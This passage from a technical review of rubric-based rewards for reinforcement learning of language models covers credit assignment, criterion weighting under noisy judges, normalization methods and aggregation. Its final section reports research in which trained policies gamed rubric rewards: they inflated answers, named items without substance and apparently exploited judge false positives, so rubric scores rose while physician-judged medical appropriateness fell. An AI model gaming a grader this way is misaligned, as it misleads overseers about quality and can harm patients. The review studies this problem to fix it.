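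A criterion such as "explains why the first correction is only partial" applies to the whole answer, so the method has to estimate which tokens are relevant to it. Zhu and colleagues do this by comparing the policy's next-token probabilities with and without the criterion in the prompt. The more the criterion changes the probabilities at a token, the more of the criterion's credit that token gets. This redistributes each criterion's credit among the tokens without changing the average credit per token.

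They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions and reported an average gain of 4.2% over ordinary rubric-based training across seven benchmarks. Their other comparisons show that finer guidance isn't always better. Ordinary rubric training raised the average score from 55.3 to 60.3. Training the policy to imitate the token probabilities it would have if it could see the rubric lowered the score to 50.4, and combining the two methods gave only 56.7. The imitation method gives feedback on every token, but that feedback doesn't depend on whether the answer met the criteria.

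*Rubrics to Tokens* describes a separate model trained to mark the relevant tokens. If an instruction forbids formulas, for example, the penalty should fall mostly on the formula. The method adds this token-level signal, at half weight, to the usual advantage for the whole response. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on instruction-following tests. Keeping the response-level signal is sensible because the marking model also makes mistakes, and even a correct verdict can reinforce the wrong words if the credit goes to the wrong tokens.

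### Separate verdicts or one informed overall grade?

Rubrics can improve training even if the judge never grades the criteria separately. Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with a single rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that could see the whole rubric. The single rating gave the best results overall. This doesn't show that separate verdicts are worse, because the two methods also differed in their scales and in who set the weights.

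A further experiment used only single ratings and changed what the judge could see. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
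| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric helped by listing what the judge should look for. In the identity, this changed $g(y)$, the average grade an answer gets. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, which probably favours training with rubrics. But the policies trained with rubrics also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

A list of criteria has to fit the question to be useful. Gunjal and colleagues also tried four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, with a separate verdict on each. These did worse than rubrics written for each question, because generic criteria miss what a particular answer needs. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports similar evidence for evaluation without training. When the verdicts on each criterion were held fixed, changing how they were weighted and grouped did not consistently improve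 accuracy.

### Less accurate graders, better policies

Viswanathan and colleagues found the strongest evidence for scoring separate items, although they did not use GRPO. They sampled two responses per prompt and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score each checklist item from 0 to 100, sometimes with help from a program. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response in each fixed pair more probable relative to the other. They ran the same training with reward models, and with the same judge but no checklist:

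| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

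Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests, even though both reward models were more accurate on most of RewardBench. The first three tests measure whether a response follows specific instructions, which is what checklists reward. The other two measure general quality, and Skywork did better than the checklist on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The result supports using checklists for detailed instructions more than it supports the general claim in the paper's title.

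The comparison between the two uses of the same judge is the most relevant here, but the two versions differed in more than the number of grades. The checklist version trained on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and used programs to check items such as "contains the word *dense*". The programs don't explain the whole gain, since the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them, compared with 70.3 for the judge alone. The choice of pairs could explain some of the remaining gain.

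The content of the checklist mattered too. Viswanathan and colleagues made their best checklists by asking a model how a set of sample responses could fail. When they asked it to write the checklist from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below the untrained model, and 72.8 on FollowBench.

DPO on fixed pairs gives the policy little opportunity to find weaknesses in the grader, so these results may not carry over to GRPO. Even with DPO, early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a general item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

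Later work has not settled the question. Zhang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, found only modest differences between judging criteria separately and judging the whole rubric in one call. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, report a much larger advantage for grading one criterion at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on short fiction and had a frozen copy of the starting model compare pairs of rollouts on each criterion. By step 1,300, another model judged the trained model's stories better than the original model's about 75% of the time. With one score for the whole rubric, the win rate levelled off between 55% and 65%.

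But their method also replaced absolute scores with comparisons and introduced the criteria one by one, with half the weight on the newest. Any of these changes could have caused the gain. On a second writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3.

### How finely to split

Fact-checking research has studied the size of the parts most directly. A fact-checking system splits a text into claims and retrieves evidence for each, and a verifier checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Splitting too little leaves several facts in one claim, so the verifier may overlook a false one. Splitting too much can remove the context needed to check a claim. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that a system splits in two. The second claim becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which a verifier can't check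 without knowing who "he" is.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split text in a way that suits a particular verifier. They couldn't specify the right size in advance, so they rewarded the model when the verifier reached the correct verdict on the resulting claims, as well as for the quality and format of the claims. The average results over six test settings were:

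| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Model trained with the verifier | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The finest and coarsest methods did worst. One reason may be that in four of the six settings, a text counted as supported only if every claim in it was supported. If the verifier wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, with each error independent of the others, it would reject about 15% of true texts split into eight claims and 37% of those split into 23. The number of claims isn't the whole explanation, because VeriScore and the trained model produced almost the same number but their scores differed by two points. DyDecomp also used a different verifier, which makes its result harder to compare.

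According to Tran and colleagues, the earlier work on DyDecomp found that the best size depends on the verifier. All of these experiments measure the accuracy of verdicts, not what a policy learns from them, but the same trade-off should apply to rubric criteria. Many of the cases of wrongly given credit that Mahmoud and colleagues classified involved compound criteria that were only partly met. Splitting such criteria could prevent some of these errors, but making them so narrow that the judge loses the context creates errors of another kind.

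The best size for a graded part also depends on what human graders can agree on. In Wu and colleagues' study, graders often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore graded relevance by clause, factual accuracy by sentence and completeness over the whole answer.

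## What do the weights on the parts do when grades are noisy?

A developer who grades an output in parts must also decide how much each part counts. In a rubric, this is the part's *nominal weight*, such as the 5 points for the right dose in the bicarbonate example. But a part's influence on the reward also depends on how well its grader separates good outputs from bad ones.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this second factor the *reward gain*. It is the gap between the average score a judge gives when a response meets a criterion and the average score it gives when the response doesn't. If $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion *k*, and $Y_k$ is 1 when the response truly meets it and 0 otherwise, then

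$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $a_k$ is the average score for responses that don't meet the criterion, $\Delta_k$ is the gain, and $\varepsilon_k$ is an error that averages zero in both cases. With a nominal weight of $w_k$, meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by $w_k\Delta_k$. This product is the *effective weight*. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is simply Youden's J for that criterion.

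Suppose a rubric gives equal weights to correctness and format. The correctness judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so its J is 0.4. A program checks the format and errs 1% of the time in each direction, so its J is 0.98. Getting the format right then raises the average reward 0.98/0.4 = 2.45 times as much as getting the answer right. A wrong answer in the right format gets a higher average reward (0.40 + 0.99 = 1.39) than a right answer in the wrong format (0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81).

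The obvious fix, multiplying the weight on correctness by 2.45, makes both answers earn 1.97 on average, but it also multiplies the correctness judge's errors by 2.45 and their variance by 2.45², or about six. When two answers are both wrong and only one has the right format, the badly formatted one gets the higher reward less than 1% of the time with equal weights, but 24% of the time with the larger weight on correctness. Under the larger weight, this happens whenever the judge accepts the badly formatted answer and rejects the other.

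### Why equal gains can give a worse ranking

Fan and colleagues tested this repair with the help of correct labels. Their judges gave each criterion a confidence score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". They rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, then checked how often the total put all the responses to a prompt in the right order, by number of criteria met. They also tried a remedy of their own, which clips extreme scores. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a fully correct order:

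| Judge and dataset | Original scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Equalizing the gains made the ranking worse in all four settings. To explain this, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three terms. The first is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, and it always favours the better response. The second comes from the unequal gains, and the third from the judge's errors. Unequal gains help when the better response meets the high-gain criteria and hurt when the worse one does. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly in the helpful case and 86.4%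 in the harmful one.

Rescaling removes the term for unequal gains but enlarges some of the errors relative to others. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and a typical error of 3, and another has a gain of 2 and a typical error of 1. Dividing each criterion's grades by its gain turns the errors into 0.15 and 0.5, so the second criterion, which the judge can barely assess, now contributes more noise than the first.

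Clipping limits the damage from any one score without enlarging the others. For each prompt, the method sorts all the scores, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. Scores below the lower median move up to it, and scores above the upper median move down to it. Almost all the benefit came from the upper limit. Clipping only from above ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping on both sides.

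Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using three random seeds per method. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on the original scores raised this to 45.8, and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.2. The difference is large given that, with the same judge on RubricHub-6, clipping had raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by only about half a point. One possible reason is that GRPO uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so an extreme score can distort the advantages without changing the ranking. The experiment did not include training on yes-or-no verdicts. Those can't take extreme values, so clipping is mainly relevant to judges that report their confidence.

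### Importance or reliability?

The repair fails because a single weight should reflect both how much the designer cares about the criterion and how much the grade can be trusted. When the grader is poor, the weight should go up to restore the criterion's lost influence, but it should also go down because the grade is less reliable.

Both aims lead to a formula. Let $v_k$ be the importance of criterion *k*. To make the average reward match the designer's priorities, the weight should be $v_k/J_k$. To make each rollout's reward the best linear estimate of its true score, it should be

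$$w_k = v_k\,\frac{J_k u_k}{J_k^2 u_k + s_k^2}$$

where $u_k$ is how much the true status varies between rollouts and $s_k^2$ is the variance of the grading errors. This assumes that the criteria, and the errors on them, are independent of one another. In the example above, if half of the answers are right and half have the right format, the formulas give very different results:

| Aim | Weight on correctness, relative to format | Pull of format, relative to correctness |
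|---|---|---|
| Match the designer's priorities on average | 2.45 | 1 |
| Equal nominal weights | 1 | 2.45 |
| Best estimate for each rollout | 0.43 | 5.8 |

The first row has some merit for training, because random errors largely cancel over many updates but a bias towards format doesn't. This argument is weaker if training is short, and it fails if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's false positives, because a larger weight then increases the reward for doing so.

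If a policy can learn to meet two criteria at once, it will eventually learn both under any positive effective weights, and the weights mainly affect which it learns first. The weights affect the final result when improving one criterion makes another worse, when training stops early, or when a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

Weighting criteria by importance can fail to improve a reward, even when the same weights define the correct answer. PointRubric gives hard requirements a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues used these official weights to define the correct order of the responses, then compared rewards that used the same weights with rewards that weighted all criteria equally. They tested ten combinations of two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. The official weights produced more correct orders than equal weights in four cases, fewer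 in four and the same number in two. Weights learned by a small network from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten cases, though often by less than two points.

### Weighting by what a verdict reveals

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, develop the reliability approach in full. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where some questions are harder than others and some separate strong students from weak ones more sharply. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats each rollout as a student and each criterion as a question. The probability that a rollout of quality *z* gets a "met" verdict on criterion *j* is

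$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains the rollout's whole pattern of verdicts, given a normal distribution of quality as the starting assumption.

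Yazdani and colleagues prove which weighted sum of verdicts has the highest ratio of signal to noise for telling apart rollouts of nearly the same quality. Its weights are proportional to

$$\frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density, the slope of $\Phi$. If two criteria have the same chance of being met, and one has twice the discrimination, it should get twice the weight. The best weights also change with *z*, so no fixed set is best for both weak and strong rollouts. Random grading errors make the verdict depend less on quality, so a noisier criterion will tend to get a lower discrimination and less weight.

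This formula doesn't include the designer's priorities. That makes sense under the theory's main assumption, that all the criteria measure one shared quality, because each criterion then matters only as evidence about that quality. It makes much less sense for a rubric such as one covering both helpfulness and safety, because a response can be very helpful but unsafe, and no single number describes both. The theory also assumes that verdicts are independent of each other once quality is known.

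The evidence for these assumptions is mixed. The fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and most of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. But when Yazdani and colleagues predicted a rollout's verdict on one criterion from its verdicts on the others, they ranked a passing rollout above a failing one only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing criteria to differ in discrimination barely improved the predictions.

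Weighting criteria by reliability can only help if some are more reliable than others, and tests with deliberate grading errors were consistent with this. When 20% of verdicts were corrupted on a subset of the criteria, Rubric Response Theory produced advantages closer to the error-free ones than counting the criteria met did. When every criterion had the same error rate, counting was slightly better.

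In training, the method raised Qwen3.5-4B's average rubric score on four datasets by 1.7 points more than GRPO with the usual rubric weights, even though the test used those same weights and GRPO was therefore trained on exactly what the test measured. The gains on medical and science questions were largest on criteria that the untrained model often missed. But on two other models, the differences in the share of criteria met were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the gain on Qwen3.5-4B could be partly luck. The same theory can also be used to choose which criteria to grade when the grading budget is limited.

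### When the part that is hard to grade loses out

Weighting each part by how reliably it is graded is risky when the most important part has the least reliable grade. The policy then gets most of its reward for format, length or tone, and little for correctness.

Economists studied a similar problem long before. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If an employer pays teachers by their students' test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 with some noise but cannot measure task 2 at all. The best bonus rate for task 1 is then

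$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of effort on the two tasks, $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in measuring task 1, and *r* is the employee's aversion to risk. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes costly, and $C_{12}$ describes how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. If both tasks are worth 1, $C_{22}$ is 1, $C_{12}$ is 0.5 and task 1 is measured exactly, the best bonus rate is 0.5. This is only half of what the measurable task is worth, because a larger bonus would draw effort away from the other task.

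For rubrics, this suggests reducing the weight on format when correctness is hard to grade and the two compete. They may compete for space in the response or for the limited distance that a KL penalty lets the policy move.

The analogy has limits. An employer has to compensate a risk-averse employee for noisy pay, which is why noise appears in the denominator. A policy needs no such compensation, but noise slows its learning. In the economic model, the best scheme can also be to keep all bonuses low and rely on a salary. GRPO has no equivalent, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change that scales all the weights equally. The nearest thing is a stronger KL penalty, which preserves more of the starting model's behavior. An employee also knows the pay scheme in advance, whereas a policy learns only from the responses it samples.

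A model can neglect one component, even when that component's grader is accurate, if another is much easier to satisfy. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. In a similar experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. If the correctness grader had also been noisy, the effective weight on correctness would have been even lower.

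### The case for equal weights

Weighting criteria by importance conflicts with weighting them by reliability, and developers rarely know how reliably each criterion is graded, so they might do best to weight everything equally. The classic argument for equal weights is in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. Adding up the standardized measurements with equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as weights fitted to data, and better than experts' overall judgements. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Choosing relevant measurements and knowing whether higher values predicted better or worse outcomes mattered more than the exact weights.

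Moderate differences in weight have little effect on the total. The four bicarbonate criteria have weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. If they vary equally and independently between answers, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.96 with the unweighted one. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98. Equal weights are a poor substitute when one criterion is far more important than the others. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 and independent criteria, the correlation between the totals is only 0.64.

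Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, provide a recent comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained three models with equal weights and with weights that GPT-4o had predicted for each criterion, then averaged the results on six benchmarks:

| Model | Equal weights | Predicted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 66.4 |

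The differences are all below one point, although the larger two models did slightly better with the predicted weights.

Dawes's argument applies only partly to training. The outcomes he predicted did not respond to his weights, but a policy changes its behaviour toward whatever the weights reward, so an equal weight on a criterion that is easy to exploit could do considerable harm. Dawes also applied equal weights to standardized measurements, which all have the same spread. If raw grades are weighted equally, a component whose grades vary more has more influence on the total.

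### Normalizing each part before adding

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, applies this kind of standardization within each group of rollouts. GRPO adds up the components and then normalizes the total. GDPO normalizes each component first:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on component *k*. It then normalizes the results once more over the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger.

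Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. These are the advantages before the step over the batch, using the standard deviation that divides by *G* − 1:

| Total rewards of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

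GRPO treats all three groups alike, even though the rollouts in the middle row differ on both rewards. GDPO gives that row a stronger update.

GDPO is less successful with rollouts that earn the same total in different ways. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three in which two rollouts meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero because the normalized values for the two criteria are exact opposites and cancel out, although Liu and colleagues claim that the advantages would be non-zero. GDPO can break such ties in larger groups, and it then favours rollouts that meet the criterion fewer others meet. Suppose one rollout in a group of four meets only the first criterion, two meet only the second, and the last meets neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, while GDPO gives +0.73 to the first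 and +0.42 to the next two if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by *G*.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish component scores with the same total even when the scores are continuous, and reports that normalizing each component separately improved the training of models that describe images. Whether this is a fault in GRPO depends on the weights. If they express exactly what the designer wants, two rollouts with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage.

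GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, the model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Part of the difference may reflect a change in effective weights, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted outputs. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, though it solved 29.8% before this training, when it usually exceeded the length limit. In programming, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO with two rewards, but made little difference with three.

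An independent comparison found less of an advantage for GDPO. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. GDPO's overall score was higher than GRPO's for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (45.0 vs. 41.4), nearly the same for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (63.3 vs. 63.2), and slightly lower for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (68.0 vs. 68.7).

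### What separate normalization does to grading errors

Dividing each component by its own standard deviation has a cost when graders err. Take a group of eight in which four answers are right and all eight have the correct format. If the format checker makes no mistakes, format contributes nothing, and the right and wrong answers get +1 and −1. Now suppose it wrongly rejects one of the right answers. Seven of eight rollouts pass on format, the standard deviation is only 0.33, and the rejected rollout gets −2.65 for format:

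| Answer | GRPO on the total | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, format accepted | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| Right, format wrongly rejected | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, format accepted | −0.77 | −0.62 |

Under GRPO, the misgraded right answer gets the same push as the wrong ones, but under GDPO the push against it is more than two and a half times as strong. The opposite error has the same effect in reverse. If no rollout meets a criterion and the judge wrongly credits one of them, that rollout gets +2.65 on that criterion. In a group of 16, it would get +3.87.

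Such cases could be common in rubric training. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout in a group. If all eight rollouts in a group meet the same 12 criteria, and the grader has an independent 1% chance of error on each of those verdicts, about 62% of groups would contain at least one such error. GDPO treats any variation as equally informative, even when all of it comes from grader errors.

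*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that keeps rubric verdicts out of the group baseline for the main reward and adds them as a separate signal for each reasoning step. An error in one rollout's verdicts then can't change that baseline for the other rollouts, but it can still affect the first rollout's own rubric signal.

### Weights that change during training

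The best weights may also change as the policy learns, because a criterion that every rollout meets no longer distinguishes between them. Several methods therefore adjust the weights automatically. *Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, introduced DIVA, which weights each checklist item by how much its scores vary between responses. POW3R, described by Yazdani and colleagues, starts from human-chosen weights and rescales them by the contrast between rollouts.

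DIVA and GDPO treat a nearly unanimous criterion in opposite ways. If seven of eight rollouts pass, the variance is 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an even split. A weight proportional to the variance therefore falls by more than half, while GDPO's division by the standard deviation makes the criterion count for more. Variance weighting reduces the harm from an isolated error, but noise raises the weight just as real differences do. If every rollout meets a criterion and the judge gives verdicts at random, the variance and the weight are both close to their maximum.

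Focal Reward looks instead at how much room for improvement is left. For each criterion, Huang and colleagues calculate the average score in the group, counting highly rewarded rollouts more, and divide it by the maximum score to get a saturation level *P* between 0 and 1. The new weight is proportional to

$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A criterion at 40% saturation has its weight multiplied by about 0.36, and one at 95% by about 0.0025, before the method rescales all the weights to keep their sum constant.

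This directs training towards neglected criteria, which could protect a difficult one such as correctness. Grading errors can undermine that protection, because *P* comes from the judge's scores. Suppose rollouts truly meet a criterion 40% of the time, but the judge also credits half of the failures. The criterion then appears 70% saturated, and its multiplier falls from 0.36 to 0.09. A lenient judge thus reduces the weight on a criterion that the policy often fails. A judge that rejects nearly everything keeps the weight high however well the policy does.

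Huang and colleagues report averages 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with the best fixed weights on all three models. They did not test what happens when the judge makes more errors on some criteria than on others.

Yazdani and colleagues compared three of the adaptive methods directly by training Qwen3.5-4B with each. The scores are the average share of rubric points earned on the four datasets:

| Reward | Score |
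|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0 |
| Fixed rubric weights | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Rubric Response Theory | 75.5 |

In a separate test, where the verdicts on 30% of the criteria were corrupted, Rubric Response Theory produced the advantages closest to the error-free ones on every dataset. The training scores are less conclusive. Adapting the weights did not always beat leaving them unchanged, and each method had only one training run, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

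## Should the parts be added up, or required together?

When a reward is a weighted sum, points for one criterion can make up for missing another. This *compensation* happens even if every verdict is correct. In the bicarbonate rubric, the right dose is worth 5 of the 16 points. An answer that meets the other three criteria but gives a dangerously wrong dose scores 11/16, or 0.69, while an answer that gives only the right dose scores 5/16, or 0.31.

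Compensation is a problem only if the designer considers a criterion indispensable, as designers often do. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate rubrics defines an "Essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But their weighted sum deducts only that criterion's share of the points for omitting it.

A large enough weight would prevent this. If the dose were worth 12 points, the other criteria could never outweigh it. But in a rubric with 30 criteria, the critical one would have to be worth more than the other 29 combined, so a single grading error on it would change more than half of the reward. The alternative is *conjunctive aggregation*, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them.

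### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers trained separate Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. Doubao-mini graded the rollouts during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the tests. The medical rubrics came from the RubricHub dataset and had about 30 criteria per prompt.

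The researchers scored the medical policies on HealthBench in two ways. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

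The researchers could see the incentive for this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

Their own method, ProRubric, has a model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Each group is worth the combined points of its criteria, and an answer earns all of them or none. For a question about pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. One group, on recognising an emergency, is worth 59 of the 233 points.

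The policy trained with ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness. Both scores were higher than those of the policy trained with the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up the groups' points, so extra material still raises the reward, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters.

### What caused the fall?

The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time. These are the results for the smaller model:

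| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped and required together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
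| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. However, these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but left only a third of the coverage gain. With a penalty a quarter as strong, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

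The test of heavier weights is less conclusive. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria would have had only about 38% of the positive weight after tripling, so the other criteria could outweigh them.

The choice of test judge doesn't explain the fall either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, the weighted-sum policy at 14.4 and ProRubric at 20.3. Scores also fell under a judge from the same family as the training judge, though by less. On answers labelled by physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it did worse on complex responses.

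These checks changed only the judge used for testing, so they don't rule out grader error in training as part of the cause. For 27.5% of all the physician criteria, a judge from the training judge's family decided that the untrained model's answer met the criterion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided that it didn't. The share was about 45% for the policy trained on the weighted sum. That policy may have learned what this family of judges wrongly accepts, as well as how to collect easy points.

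Regrouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But a single score for the whole list and partial credit for each group both did at least as well, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't claim that all-or-nothing credit is the better rule. In all the more successful versions, no criterion earned points on its own.

A model can score high on a rubric and still give appropriate answers. The researchers also trained a model to imitate answers that had each scored highest on the rubric among six samples. It matched ProRubric on coverage and reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. However, the larger model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond.

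### Where the fall was smaller or absent

To compare domains, the researchers used four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. These are the changes from the untrained model:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
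| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing was the only domain without a fall, and the researchers don't know why. Merely naming an item earned no detectable reward in writing, but the same was true in science, where there was still a fall. Science rubrics often require real derivations, so the policy could not score by naming things, though it could still gain by adding correct material that nobody had asked for.

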